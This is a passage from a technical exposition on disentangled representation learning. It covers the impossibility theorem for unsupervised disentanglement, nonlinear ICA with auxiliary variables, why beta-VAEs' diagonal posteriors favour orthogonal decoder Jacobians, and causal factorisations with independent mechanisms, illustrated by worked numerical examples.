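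This limits what a penalty on total correlation can achieve. A sufficiently flexible encoder could apply the Darmois construction to any informative continuous code, however thoroughly it mixes the true factors. The resulting code would have zero total correlation and contain the same information about the picture.

### The impossibility theorem

Buchholz, Besserve and Schölkopf (2022), in *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, list a second source of false solutions, transformations that mix the true sources but leave their joint distribution unchanged. Locatello and colleagues used such transformations to prove that unsupervised disentanglement is impossible without further assumptions. Their theorem concerns latent variables z with at least two coordinates and a density of the form p(z) = p(z₁) × … × p(z_d). It establishes that there are infinitely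 many invertible functions f with two properties:

- f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z.
- Every coordinate of f(z) depends on every coordinate of z. In symbols, ∂fᵢ/∂zⱼ ≠ 0 for all i and j, except perhaps on a set of probability zero.

The proof constructs f explicitly. For example, suppose that size and hue are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and take a square with size 0.50 and hue 0.84.

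1. Replace each coordinate by its cumulative probability, P(zᵢ ≤ value), which makes it uniform. In the example it already is.
2. Apply the inverse of the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian to each coordinate. The pair becomes (0, 0.99), and across the dataset the coordinates are now independent standard Gaussians.
3. Multiply by an orthogonal matrix with no zero entries, which rotates or reflects the points. The matrix that gives (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2 will do, and it turns the pair into (0.70, −0.70). The coordinates are still independent standard Gaussians, by the argument above, but each now depends on both size and hue.
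4. Undo steps 2 and 1 for each coordinate separately. The pair becomes (0.76, 0.24), and across the dataset the coordinates are again independent and uniform.

If the hue rises to 0.98 while the size stays at 0.50, the new pair is (0.93, 0.07), so changing one factor has changed both coordinates. For higher dimensions, Locatello and colleagues give a formula for infinitely many suitable matrices.

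The decoder can compensate for the mixing. If ẑ = f(z), a new decoder can first compute f⁻¹(ẑ) and then produce the same picture as the old one. Because ẑ and z have the same prior distribution, both models generate every picture with the same probability, and both have zero total correlation. A learner that has only the pictures therefore cannot determine which model produced them, even though a code that is disentangled with respect to z is completely entangled with respect to ẑ.

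Zhang and Chan (2008) had already constructed mixtures with independent outputs by converting variables to Gaussians. Locatello and colleagues considered their theorem new mainly because it explicitly constructs two sets of latent variables that are completely entangled with each other.

The theorem rules out any method that recovers the true factors from unlabelled observations for every generative model with independent factors. More data or a better measure of independence would not help. A method could still succeed on particular data, where the true decoder may be simpler or smoother than its scrambled alternatives. Machine-learning researchers use the term inductive bias for whatever leads a method to select one model over others that fit equally well. Locatello and colleagues stress that success requires an inductive bias towards a specific set of solutions, and that those solutions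 must match the process that generated the data.

The proof requires a density, so it does not directly cover discrete factors, such as shape in dSprites. It also assumes independent factors, although Locatello and colleagues expected a similar result without that assumption. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues, 2019) gives an argument for any fixed prior, including dependent ones. It uses the Darmois construction to turn dependent latent variables into independent ones, then applies the same steps. Replacing the VAE's prior with a fixed dependent one therefore does not solve the problem.

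### More than 12,000 trained models

Locatello and colleagues then tested whether the inductive biases of existing methods were good enough in practice. They compared six methods: beta-VAE, FactorVAE, beta-TCVAE, DIP-VAE-I, DIP-VAE-II and AnnealedVAE. AnnealedVAE is their name for Burgess and colleagues' method, which gradually raises the code's capacity. They trained each method on seven datasets, using six regularisation strengths and 50 random seeds for each strength, which gave 12,600 models in total. The seed controls the random parts of training, such as the network's initial weights. All models had the same network architecture and ten latent coordinates.

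In four of the datasets (dSprites, Cars3D, SmallNORB and Shapes3D), the factors fully determined each picture. The other three were versions of dSprites with randomly coloured shapes, noisy backgrounds, or backgrounds from Munch's *The Scream*. All six scores used to measure disentanglement required the true factors. For example, the mutual information gap measures how much more information about a factor the best coordinate contains than the second-best, while modularity measures whether each coordinate depends on at most one factor. All the scores except modularity tended to rank models similarly, but the strength of their agreement varied between datasets.

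No method was consistently best, and their scores overlapped heavily. On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variance in scores, and method and regularisation strength together explained 59%. The remaining 41% was due to the random seed, so a run with a poor setting and a lucky seed often beat one with a good setting and an unlucky seed.

The codes were also less independent than the training objectives were designed to make them. Although a VAE samples its codes during training, researchers usually use the encoder's mean as the representation. Locatello and colleagues estimated the total correlation of both by fitting Gaussian distributions. As regularisation increased, total correlation generally fell for the sampled codes but generally rose for the means. The exception was DIP-VAE-I, which directly penalises covariance between the means.

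The encoder's noise can make the sampled coordinates much less correlated than their means. Suppose the means of two coordinates each have variance 0.2 and their correlation is 0.9, and the encoder adds independent noise with variance 0.8 to each. The covariance is 0.18 and each sampled coordinate has variance 1, so the correlation between samples is only 0.18. For Gaussian variables, the total correlation would be about 0.83 nats for the means and 0.02 nats for the samples. A total correlation penalty on the samples would therefore be small despite the strong dependence between the means, which people use as the code.

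The large effect of the seed would be tolerable if one could recognise the good runs. Locatello and colleagues tested whether quantities that need no labels, including reconstruction error, the KL term, the ELBO and total correlation, could predict disentanglement. They found some correlations but no clear pattern. They also tried choosing the best setting on one dataset, where labels were available, and applying it elsewhere with a new seed. The table gives the share of trials in which the resulting model did at least as well as a randomly chosen one.

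| | Same dataset | Different dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Same score | 80.7% | 59.3% |
| Different score | 62.6% | 54.9% |

A random choice would succeed roughly 50% of the time. Settings therefore transferred well to a new seed on the same dataset with the same score, but poorly to a new dataset without labels, which is the case that matters in practice.

Higher disentanglement also did not reliably help later learning. Locatello and colleagues compared a classifier's accuracy after training on 100 labelled examples with its accuracy after training on 10,000, to see whether the gap was smaller for more disentangled representations. They advised caution about the result because few of their models were reliably disentangled.

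Dependence between factors cannot explain these failures, at least on dSprites. Better settings may exist, since the study tested only one architecture and six strengths per method, fixed in advance. Some runs scored well, so VAEs evidently have some useful bias, but neither the objective nor any label-free check made good results reliable.

### Independence given an auxiliary variable

One way to obtain a guarantee is to observe something more than x. Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2019), in *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning*, proposed a general framework in which each observation comes with an auxiliary variable u, such as the time of a recording or a class label. The latent variables must be independent once u is known:

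p(z|u) = p(z₁|u) × … × p(zₙ|u).

The true factors may be dependent in the dataset as a whole. *Self-sufficient Independent Component Analysis for Demixing Flows* (2025) gives the example of two signals that both depend on the same angle u, with independent noise added to each. Sharing the angle makes the signals dependent, but for any given angle only the noise varies.

An example with two Gaussian latent variables shows why u helps. Suppose u is a class label, and within each class the variables are independent with mean 0. Their variances are 1 and 1 in the first class, and 4 and 1 in the second. Rotating the variables by 45 degrees leaves them independent in the first class but gives them a covariance of ½(4 − 1) = 1.5 in the second. The learner can therefore reject a code with rotated coordinates, because it violates the assumption that the variables are independent given u.

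Changes in the mean alone are not enough to identify the true factors. If the variances are always 1 and only the means differ between classes, a rotation changes the means but keeps the coordinates independent in every class, so the rotated code satisfies the assumption just as well as the true one does.

Khemakhem and colleagues built this idea into the identifiable VAE, or iVAE. Its prior is p(z|u) instead of a fixed p(z), with parameters that a network learns from u, and its encoder receives both x and u. Training maximises

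E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x, u) ‖ p(z|u)).

Their theorem requires the decoder to give different pictures for different codes, and each p(zᵢ|u) to belong to the exponential family, a broad class that includes the Gaussians. With n latent variables and k adjustable parameters for each, it also requires at least nk + 1 values of u whose parameter settings differ in linearly independent ways. For a Gaussian with a variable mean and variance, k is 2, so the four factors of the square-drawing program would need at least nine values of u. Under some further technical conditions, the model then recovers the latent variables, though possibly in a different order and with a separate function applied to each.

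In simulations, the iVAE's coordinates had an average correlation above 95% with the true latent variables they were matched to. The VAE, beta-VAE and beta-TCVAE, which do not use u, did not recover those variables. This comparison shows the value of u more than any advantage of the rest of the model. The simulated data also satisfied the theorem's assumptions, which real pictures and their labels may not. For example, if size and hue remain dependent within every class, they are not conditionally independent given the label.

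Later work has relaxed or extended parts of this scheme. Khemakhem, Monti and colleagues (2020), in *ICE-BeeM*, proved similar results for energy-based models, which assign a score to each observation given u and need no decoder. Manring and Huang (2026), in *Kinks vs. Smoothness*, describe an extension by Hälvä and Hyvärinen in which u is the unobserved state of a hidden Markov model, so the learner must infer it from the order of the data. *Self-sufficient Independent Component Analysis for Demixing Flows* gives each signal its own auxiliary variable, which must contain everything useful for predicting that signal. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026) studies how many examples such methods need, which theorems about perfectly known distributions do not address. Paired observations and interventions can provide similar extra information.

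### Restricting how the factors combine

The other main approach needs no auxiliary variable but restricts the function f. Buchholz and colleagues proved identifiability for conformal maps, which preserve angles, so that small changes in different factors move the observation in perpendicular directions. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (Zheng, Ng and Zhang, 2022) keeps the assumption of independent sources and adds a condition on which sources affect which observed variables. *Diverse Influence Component Analysis* (Nguyen and Fu, 2025) does not require independent sources, but they must have sufficiently different effects on the observation.

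Manring and Huang kept full independence and restricted f only mildly. They assumed that f and its inverse are real analytic, meaning that each equals its Taylor series near every point. Networks with smooth activation functions such as tanh meet this condition for f. But they also had to assume that the sources' densities have kinks, which are sudden changes of slope like the one at the peak of the Laplace distribution.

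To see why kinks help, let h be the map from the true sources to an alternative code with the same distribution, and let ρ be the density of each source. The change-of-variables formula gives

Σᵢ log ρ(sᵢ) − Σᵢ log ρ(hᵢ(s)) = log |det J(s)|,

where J is the Jacobian of h, the matrix of its partial derivatives. The right-hand side is smooth, so the kinks on the left must cancel. For Laplace sources centred on zero, log ρ(sᵢ) has a kink wherever sᵢ = 0, so some coordinate of h must have its own kink in exactly the same places. The rest of the proof shows that this coordinate can only be sᵢ or −sᵢ. The earlier trick of converting to Gaussians and rotating does not give a counterexample here, because the Laplace distribution's cumulative function is not analytic at the peak.

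In simulations with 25 Laplace sources and tanh networks, the average matched correlation was 0.95 for one kind of mixing and 0.92 for another. With Gaussian sources, it was 0.42 for both. The activation function also mattered. With five Laplace sources and the first kind of mixing, tanh networks reached 0.94, but networks with leaky ReLU, which is not smooth, reached only 0.14.

The theorem also covers Laplace distributions with their tails cut off, but in the 25-source experiments these gave correlations of only about 0.40. Manring and Huang had predicted this failure. On a bounded range, analytic functions can approximate the false solutions arbitrarily closely, so training may find a close approximation of a solution the theorem excludes. Infinitely precise knowledge of the distribution would reveal the difference, but a trained network does not have it.

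Manring and Huang trained ten models on real data, the daily returns of 15 companies' shares, and compared every pair. The average matched correlation between models was 0.87 with a Laplace prior and 0.52 with a Gaussian one. This is evidence of consistency between training runs, but not that the recovered sources are the true ones, which are unknown. Factors in pictures may not have suitable kinks. If positions are spread evenly over a range, as they might be in the square-drawing program, their density has no kink inside that range, and the theorem does not apply.

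## Why do beta-VAEs sometimes find the true factors anyway?

Trained beta-VAEs often align individual coordinates with the true factors, even though a rotated code that mixes size and hue fits a VAE's usual prior as well as one that separates them. Burgess and colleagues suspected that a restriction on the encoder's noise causes this alignment, and later theory and experiments mostly support this explanation.

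A standard VAE adds independent noise to each coordinate of a picture's code, so the covariance matrix of the approximate posterior q(z|x), the distribution of codes for that picture, has zeros off the diagonal. Designers chose this diagonal posterior mainly because it is easy to compute. Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018) proved in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)* that rotating the code would leave the ELBO unchanged if the posterior could rotate with it. But a diagonal posterior usually stops being diagonal when it rotates, so the restriction can favour some orientations over others.

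### A two-coordinate example

The effect depends on the decoder's Jacobian, a matrix that describes how the picture responds to small changes in the code. Column j contains the rate at which each pixel changes as coordinate j increases. Two columns are orthogonal if their dot product is zero, meaning the two coordinates move the picture in perpendicular directions. Jacobian orthogonality means that every pair of columns is orthogonal.

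Suppose an observation has only two numbers, x₁ = 3z₁ and x₂ = z₂, where z₁ is size and z₂ is hue, both independent standard Gaussians. The Jacobian has columns (3, 0) and (0, 1), which are orthogonal. If the encoder adds noise with standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, the average squared error that this noise causes in the reconstruction is

9σ₁² + σ₂².

The encoder cannot remove the noise entirely, because precise codes have a high KL penalty. When the noise is small, this penalty depends on it almost entirely through −ln(σ₁σ₂), so we can fix the product σ₁σ₂ at some value s and find the division of noise that minimises the error. The minimum is 6s, reached when σ₂ = 3σ₁. Size has three times the effect of hue, so the standard deviation of its noise is a third of hue's.

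Now use the rotated code a = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and b = (z₁ − z₂)/√2. A decoder can reproduce the same observations from it, with columns (3/√2, 1/√2) and (3/√2, −1/√2). Both columns have squared length 5, and their dot product is 4. The error from the noise is now

5σₐ² + 5σ_b²,

which is at least 10s for the same KL cost. The rotated code fits the prior just as well, but its noise does more damage. If the noise in a and b could have a correlation of −0.8, the error would fall back to 6s, but a diagonal posterior does not allow that.

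With two coordinates, the smallest possible error is 2s times the product of the column lengths. That product is 3 for the original code and 5 for the rotated one. The columns form the sides of a parallelogram whose area is 3 in both cases, because rotating the code does not change the area. The product of the two side lengths is never less than the area, and equals it only when the sides are perpendicular.

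This mechanism does not always select the true factors. If size and hue had equally strong effects, the columns would stay perpendicular under any rotation, and the noise would favour no particular rotation. If the true columns were not perpendicular, the noise would favour mixtures of the factors that did give perpendicular columns. *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures* (Zietlow, Rolínek and Martius, 2021) proves, for a simplified objective, that in the linear case the VAE selects the same directions as principal component analysis. *On Implicit Regularization in β-VAEs* (2020) reports that a diagonal covariance led to a unique solution in a simple model, apart from the order and sign of the coordinates.

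### From the example to neural networks

A neural decoder is nonlinear, so its Jacobian varies from one code to another. Rolínek and colleagues treated the decoder as linear near each picture's code, using its Jacobian there. They also assumed that every coordinate is either precise or pure noise that the decoder ignores, which held for at least 90% of training time in their experiments. They fixed the total KL term and minimised the logarithm of the reconstruction error caused by noise in the codes. In every optimal solution, the Jacobian at each picture's code has orthogonal columns. The real VAE objective doesn't include the logarithm, but they obtained the same result without it for one picture at a time. The VAE therefore behaves somewhat like PCA, except that its directions can differ between parts of the data.

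Reizinger, Gresele and colleagues (2022), in *Embrace the Gap*, derived the effect without approximating the decoder by a straight line. They studied what happens as the decoder's own noise becomes very small. The best encoder then approximately inverts the decoder, and the ELBO approaches

log p(x) − [Σₖ ln‖Jₖ‖ − ln|det J|],

where ‖Jₖ‖ is the length of column k and |det J| is the volume of the box that the columns span. The part in brackets is a penalty that is zero only when the columns are orthogonal. In the example above, it is zero for the original code and 2 ln √5 − ln 3 ≈ 0.51 nats for the rotated one, although both decoders assign the same log-probability to every observation.

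The penalty comes from a mismatch between the encoder's diagonal posterior and the true posterior, which is the distribution of codes that could have produced a given picture under the decoder and prior. With little decoder noise, the true posterior's covariance is nearly proportional to the inverse of JᵀJ, the matrix of dot products between the columns of J. A diagonal posterior can match this only if the columns are orthogonal. Otherwise a gap remains between the ELBO and the log-probability, and training can reduce it by making the columns more orthogonal.

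On pictures of simple coloured shapes, Reizinger and colleagues found that an ordinary VAE recovered horizontal position, vertical position, size and colour with correlations between 0.93 and 1.00. Recovery improved during training as the penalty fell. But they gave the model a prior of the same type as the true factors' distribution. Unlike a Gaussian, that prior has preferred directions, so it may have helped to fix the orientation. Their theorem also requires as many latent variables as pixels. It does not explain why a large β helps, because multiplying the KL term by β is equivalent to multiplying the decoder's noise variance by β, which moves the model away from the low-noise limit.

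Allen (2024), in *Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation*, used an exact identity that applies at any noise level. If Σ is the covariance of the best Gaussian posterior for a picture and τ² is the decoder's noise variance, then

Σ⁻¹ = I + (1/(βτ²)) E[JᵀJ − R].

Here E is an average over the picture's codes, and R combines the reconstruction errors with the decoder's second derivatives, which measure its curvature. R is zero for a linear decoder. In the example, JᵀJ is diagonal for the original code, with entries 9 and 1, but for the rotated code it has 5s on the diagonal and 4s elsewhere. A diagonal posterior can be the best Gaussian posterior only if the right-hand side is also diagonal.

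For a curved decoder, this requirement is weaker than orthogonality, because only the average has to be diagonal and off-diagonal parts of JᵀJ could cancel against those of R. Allen suggests that this may be why disentanglement varies so much between training runs. The identity also implies that β matters, because a larger β widens the posteriors. The pressure then applies over more of the latent space, and the posteriors of neighbouring pictures overlap more.

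Allen's definition of disentanglement requires orthogonal columns and that the strength of each coordinate's effect not depend on the other coordinates. The square-drawing program fails the second requirement because sliding a large square sideways changes more pixels than sliding a small one. Even a code with exactly one factor per coordinate would therefore not meet the definition.

### Independence without orthogonality

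A normalising flow is a neural network that turns data into latent variables through an invertible function, so it can compute the exact probability of each observation. It usually has the same standard Gaussian prior as a VAE, but it has no noisy encoder. Simon and colleagues used flows to argue that pressure towards independence cannot explain why VAEs disentangle. If q(z) is the distribution of a flow's codes over the dataset, its average training loss is

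constant + KL(q(z) ‖ Πⱼ q(zⱼ)) + Σⱼ KL(q(zⱼ) ‖ p(zⱼ)).

The constant is the entropy of the data, which training cannot change, and the next term is the total correlation. Training a flow therefore directly penalises dependence between its coordinates, yet standard flows do not generally disentangle.

Simon and colleagues compared models on simulated data with six independent factors whose true Jacobian had orthogonal columns. The plain flow's average matched correlation with the factors was 0.71. With a penalty on non-orthogonal columns, the same kind of flow reached 0.96, while a VAE reached 0.82 and a beta-TCVAE 0.89. Both flows had the same pressure towards independence, but only the one with the penalty recovered the factors well, so the comparison separates the effect of orthogonality from that of independence. The data were designed to suit the penalty, so the result doesn't show that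 orthogonality works for pictures in general.

*From Core to Detail* (Galperin and Köthe, 2026) compared the features that flows learned on CelebA from different random seeds. Plain flows reproduced no features across seeds, whereas flows with an orthogonality penalty reproduced up to 150. Tuned beta-VAE variants reproduced at most 16. This is evidence that orthogonality makes the features repeatable, but only indirect evidence that they are correct, because the true factors of these photographs are unknown.

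### Replacing the diagonal posterior

Simon and colleagues also ran the opposite test, starting with a beta-VAE and removing the restriction that favours orthogonality. They replaced its diagonal posterior with a normalising flow, which can represent dependent noise, and kept the rest of the architecture, the training procedure and the form of the objective. They argued that if independence were what mattered, the more flexible model should do at least as well, because it can match the prior better.

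It did worse on all five scores on both dSprites and Shapes3D, a dataset of computer-generated pictures of a coloured object in a room. The table gives averages over ten random seeds. The DCI score measures whether each coordinate is useful for predicting only one factor. Kumar and colleagues introduced the SAP score with DIP-VAE.

| Score | dSprites, diagonal | dSprites, flow | Shapes3D, diagonal | Shapes3D, flow |
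|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCI | 0.188 | 0.098 | 0.535 | 0.184 |
| Mutual information gap | 0.107 | 0.044 | 0.228 | 0.062 |
| SAP | 0.047 | 0.020 | 0.066 | 0.027 |
| Beta-VAE score | 0.824 | 0.733 | 0.968 | 0.803 |
| FactorVAE score | 0.652 | 0.602 | 0.839 | 0.714 |

The diagonal model's scores varied widely between seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.30 for DCI on Shapes3D. But average DCI still dropped by about 2.8 standard errors on dSprites and 3.6 on Shapes3D, so the drops are unlikely to be due to chance.

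The harder question is whether the loss of orthogonality caused the drop. A flow posterior changes several other things:

- It may change how much information the code contains and how many coordinates the model uses, even with the same β.
- It allows dependence between coordinates within a single picture's posterior. The penalty on total correlation has the same weight as before, but the total correlation that results may be different.
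- It adds parameters and may be harder to train.
- It removes a limit on what the model can represent. *Beyond Diagonal Covariance* (2025) points out that some curved surfaces have no orthogonal coordinates at all, so a VAE with a diagonal posterior cannot represent them well.

Simon and colleagues did not report the total correlation, reconstruction error or any measure of orthogonality for the flow-posterior model, so their results don't rule out these explanations. An earlier experiment by Rolínek and colleagues helps because it made a smaller change and measured the Jacobian. They kept the posterior Gaussian but let its noise be correlated. On dSprites, the decoder's distance from orthogonality rose from 0.76 to 1.73, close to the 1.86 of a random decoder, and the disentanglement score fell from 0.33 to 0.12. Among beta-VAEs that differed only in random initialisation and training length,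 those with more orthogonal decoders had higher disentanglement scores.

Allen made the same comparison over a range of β. With diagonal posteriors, both disentanglement and the diagonality of JᵀJ broadly increased with β, while correlated posteriors showed no clear trend. Together, these experiments are good evidence that the diagonal posterior matters and that it acts at least partly through orthogonality. A more direct test would keep the flow posterior and add an explicit orthogonality penalty. If the disentanglement scores recovered, most of the other explanations would become unlikely.

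### Small changes to the pictures

Favouring orthogonal columns helps only if the true factors change the picture in roughly perpendicular directions, as they do in the square-drawing program. Moving a square to the right brightens pixels along its right edge and darkens pixels along its left edge. Growing it about its centre brightens both edges, so their contributions to the dot product cancel. But if position meant the top-left corner and the square grew from there, only the right and bottom edges would move, and the dot product between the changes due to size and horizontal position would not be zero. Reizinger and colleagues suspected that they succeeded because they had chosen data with suitable factors.

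Zietlow and colleagues tested this dependence on the data by altering dSprites and Shapes3D while keeping the factors unchanged and independent. They trained beta-VAEs from many random starts and picked the runs with the most disentangled and the most entangled codes. They then trained another network to add a faint pattern to each picture so that the entangled code would give better reconstructions than the disentangled one. No pixel could change by more than 0.1 on dSprites or 0.175 on Shapes3D. As a control, they added random noise of the same maximum size instead.

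On Shapes3D, the beta-VAE's average mutual information gap fell from 0.60 to 0.09 with the patterns, but was 0.66 with random noise. The patterns also lowered the beta-TCVAE's score from 0.58 to 0.24 and FactorVAE's from 0.27 to 0.07. Permutation contrastive learning scored 0.44 without the patterns and 0.47 with them. It is a nonlinear ICA method that learns from the order of pictures in a sequence and has no VAE-style encoder noise. The factors could therefore still be recovered, at least by a method with access to order in time.

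The results were less clear on dSprites, where the patterns lowered the beta-VAE's score from 0.23 to 0.07, but random noise alone lowered it to 0.14. The choice of score also mattered. On Shapes3D, the patterns lowered the beta-VAE's DCI score from 0.73 to 0.43, but random noise alone lowered it to 0.56.

The entangled runs on the original Shapes3D pictures often mixed wall colour and viewing angle in the same way. Two coordinates formed a plane in which direction from the centre gave the colour and distance gave the angle. Polar grid lines cross at right angles, as Cartesian ones do, so a preference for orthogonality does not necessarily rule out such a code.

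Zietlow and colleagues designed the patterns to mislead beta-VAEs, so the experiment does not measure how often ordinary data would do the same. They left open whether real-world data reliably has the alignment that these models exploit.

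## What is a causal factorisation, and why is it called disentangled?

Causal researchers start by asking whether one factor causes another, which the beta-VAE and related methods do not model. A causal factorisation writes a joint distribution as a product with one term per variable, and each term describes how that variable responds to its direct causes. It is called "disentangled" because the terms are separate from one another, even though the variables may be strongly dependent.

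### Structural causal models

Take a set of weather stations, each with an altitude A, an average annual temperature T and a yearly number of days with snow cover, S. Suppose that altitude affects temperature, and that it affects snow only through temperature. A structural causal model expresses this as one assignment per variable:

- A := U_A
- T := f(A, U_T)
- S := g(T, U_S)

The U's are noise terms, which stand for everything else that affects each variable. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (Schölkopf and von Kügelgen, 2022) gives the general form as Xᵢ := fᵢ(PAᵢ, Uᵢ), where PAᵢ denotes the parents of Xᵢ, its direct causes among the variables in the model. The sign := means that the right-hand side determines the left, as in a programming language. Even if we could solve the second line for A, that would not make altitude an effect of temperature.

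The causal graph has an arrow from each parent to its effect, here A → T → S. Researchers usually assume that the graph has no cycles, so one can compute each variable after its causes.

An intervention replaces one assignment and keeps the others. Heating the surroundings of a station until its annual average is 12 degrees replaces the second line with T := 12. The snow cover changes, because the third line computes it from T, but the altitude stays the same. Finding a station where T happens to be 12 is different, because a warm station is probably at a low altitude. The notation do(T := 12) distinguishes the intervention from the observation. Softer interventions change the function or the noise without fixing the variable's value.

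The distribution of passive observations does not determine what an intervention will do. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen illustrate this with two genes whose activity has the same positive correlation with a trait. One gene causes the trait, so switching it off weakens the trait. The other only shares a cause with the trait, so switching it off has no effect.

### From independent noise to a product of mechanisms

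By the chain rule of probability, any three variables satisfy

P(a, t, s) = P(a) P(t|a) P(s|a, t).

The causal model simplifies the last term. Once t is known, S = g(t, U_S) depends only on U_S. The first two assignments compute A and T from U_A and U_T. If the noise terms are independent, learning a and t therefore gives no information about U_S, and altitude cannot improve a prediction of snow that already uses temperature. So P(s|a, t) = P(s|t), and

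P(a, t, s) = P(a) P(t|a) P(s|t).

The same argument applies to each variable in any model without cycles, provided that the noise terms are independent. It gives the causal factorisation,

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁|pa₁) × … × P(xₙ|paₙ),

where paᵢ stands for the values of the parents of Xᵢ. Each term is a mechanism. Janzing and Schölkopf (2008), in *Causal inference using the algorithmic Markov condition*, present a proof for an equivalent property, the causal Markov condition: given its parents, a variable is independent of every other variable that it does not affect, directly or indirectly.

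We can also use the factorisation to calculate the result of an intervention that fixes a variable, by deleting that variable's term and keeping the rest. For example, after do(T := 12), the distribution of altitude and snow is P(a) P(s|T = 12).

This works only if the noise terms are independent. Suppose the model leaves out latitude, and the high stations in the data are mostly further south. The noise in temperature then includes the effect of latitude, which is correlated with altitude. P(a) P(t|a) still equals the joint distribution of altitude and temperature, but P(t|a) now combines the effects of altitude and latitude, so it would give the wrong temperature for a station moved straight uphill. The assumption that there are no such hidden common causes is called causal sufficiency.

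### Altitude and temperature

The chain rule works in any order, so three variables have six such factorisations, all correct. Starting with snow, for example, gives P(s) P(t|s) P(a|t). Schölkopf and colleagues call factorisations that do not follow the causal graph entangled, because a change in one physical mechanism will usually alter many of their terms.

Their example compares weather stations in Austria and Switzerland. The two countries have different distributions of altitude, but altitude affects temperature through much the same physics in both. Some invented numbers make the effect visible. Let

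T = 15 − 0.0065A + noise,

where the noise has a standard deviation of 1 degree. Let altitudes be Gaussian with a mean of 1,000 m in both countries, but with a standard deviation σ of 500 m in one and 200 m in the other. The slope for predicting altitude from temperature is the covariance of the two divided by the variance of T:

−0.0065σ² / (0.0065²σ² + 1).

For σ = 500 this is −1,625/11.56 ≈ −141 m per degree. For σ = 200 it is −260/2.69 ≈ −97 m per degree.

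| Term | Quantity | σ = 500 m | σ = 200 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(A) | Standard deviation of altitude | 500 m | 200 m |
| P(T\|A) | Slope of T on A | −0.0065 | −0.0065 |
| P(T\|A) | Remaining spread of T | 1 degree | 1 degree |
| P(T) | Standard deviation of temperature | 3.4 degrees | 1.6 degrees |
| P(A\|T) | Slope of A on T | −141 | −97 |
| P(A\|T) | Remaining spread of A | 147 m | 122 m |

Only the distribution of altitude differs between the countries, so only P(A) changes in the causal factorisation, P(A) P(T|A), whereas both terms change in the entangled factorisation, P(T) P(A|T). When altitudes vary less, noise accounts for a larger share of the temperature differences, so the slope of A on T becomes shallower and an unusually warm station is weaker evidence of low altitude.

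The difference matters when someone reuses a term in a new country. For a station in the second country with a temperature of 12.5 degrees, the backward rule from the first country predicts an altitude of about 440 m, but the correct prediction is about 610 m. The forward rule, which predicts temperature from altitude, needs no correction.

A change in the other mechanism has a similar effect. If the first country's climate warms by 2 degrees at every altitude, the 15 in the formula becomes 17 and P(A) stays the same. In the entangled factorisation, both factors change, because the average temperature rises by 2 degrees and the predicted altitude for any given temperature rises by about 280 m.

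### Independent causal mechanisms

Independent noise terms are enough to produce the factorisation, but they do not ensure that its factors can change separately. That requires a further assumption, the principle of independent causal mechanisms. Under this principle, changing one mechanism does not change the others (no influence), and knowing some mechanisms gives no information about another (no information).

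In *Causality for Machine Learning*, Schölkopf (2019) illustrates the principle with vision. We normally assume that an object is independent of where we view it from. The Beuchet chair is an optical illusion made of two separate objects that look like a single chair from one spot. Its maker had to arrange the parts to suit that viewpoint, so the arrangement contains information about the viewpoint. A virtual-reality headset goes further by tracking the wearer's head and changing the picture accordingly, so the viewpoint influences the scene.

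Schölkopf and colleagues trace the idea to economics, where Trygve Haavelmo assumed in 1944 that changing one equation of a model would leave the others unchanged.

They derive the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis from the no-influence part: small changes in a distribution should usually affect only a few terms of the causal factorisation. In one of their examples, a robot moves a finger and a cube falls. The change is small when described by the positions of the finger and cube, but it alters many pixels in the picture. If the lighting changed instead, every pixel might change. The hypothesis therefore offers a way to compare representations, since most changes should look simple when described with the right causal variables. A single change that affects many mechanisms would not refute the hypothesis, because it concerns only what usually happens.

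### Information shared by mechanisms

The no-information part needs a more exact definition. Ordinary statistical information concerns random variables, whereas the rule that links altitude to temperature is one fixed object. Janzing and Schölkopf therefore used Kolmogorov complexity. The complexity K(x) of a string of bits x is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. *Learning Independent Causal Mechanisms* (2017) gives the corresponding measure of shared information:

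I(x : y) = K(x) + K(y) − K(x, y).

This is the saving from describing two objects together instead of separately. To apply it, one writes each mechanism as a string. Two mechanisms are independent if a joint description saves nothing, apart from a constant that does not depend on the mechanisms. For the true causal graph, the shortest description of the whole distribution should then be as long as the shortest descriptions of its mechanisms added together:

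K(P(X₁, …, Xₙ)) = K(P(X₁|PA₁)) + … + K(P(Xₙ|PAₙ)).

One of Janzing and Schölkopf's examples shows how this can reveal a causal direction. A machine has a switch X, which is equally likely to be at −1 or 1, and produces rods whose length Y is Gaussian with mean μ + λX and standard deviation σ. With μ = 100, λ = 3 and σ = 1, the lengths cluster around 97 and 103.

In the causal direction, P(X) is a fair coin, which takes almost nothing to describe, and P(Y|X) requires the three numbers μ, λ and σ. In the backward direction, P(Y) is a curve with two peaks, and describing it already takes all three numbers. The remaining term is

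P(X = 1|y) = ½[1 + tanh(λ(y − μ)/σ²)],

which requires μ and λ/σ² again. Describing the two backward terms separately therefore repeats information. If length really set the switch, it would be a strange coincidence that the switching point lay at exactly 100, midway between the peaks, and that the steepness of the curve matched their spacing and width. Janzing and Schölkopf also considered changing the curve so that it no longer matched the peaks. The joint distribution then stops being a pair of Gaussians and needs more numbers to describe it.

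Mechanisms can share information even without noise. Let X be uniform between 0 and 1, and let Y = X². The distribution of X has nothing to do with the choice of squaring, but the density of Y is 1/(2√y), which is also the slope of the inverse function X = √Y. Schölkopf describes the general case, in which a cause's distribution and an increasing function are chosen independently. The effect's values then pile up where the function is flat, so the effect's distribution contains information about the inverse function.

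*Toward Universal Laws of Outlier Propagation* (2025) restates the algorithmic condition for individual observations. Given a variable's mechanism and its parents' values, the other mechanisms and the variables earlier in the causal order do not help compress its value further.

No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity for every string, so practical methods have to substitute cruder measures of simplicity. *Causal de Finetti* (Guo, Tóth and colleagues, 2022) offers a statistical definition of independent mechanisms for data that come in groups. Suppose the stations come from many countries. Let θ describe the distribution of altitudes in a country and ψ the rule linking altitude to temperature there. Both vary from country to country, so we can treat them as random variables. The mechanisms are independent if θ and ψ are statistically independent.

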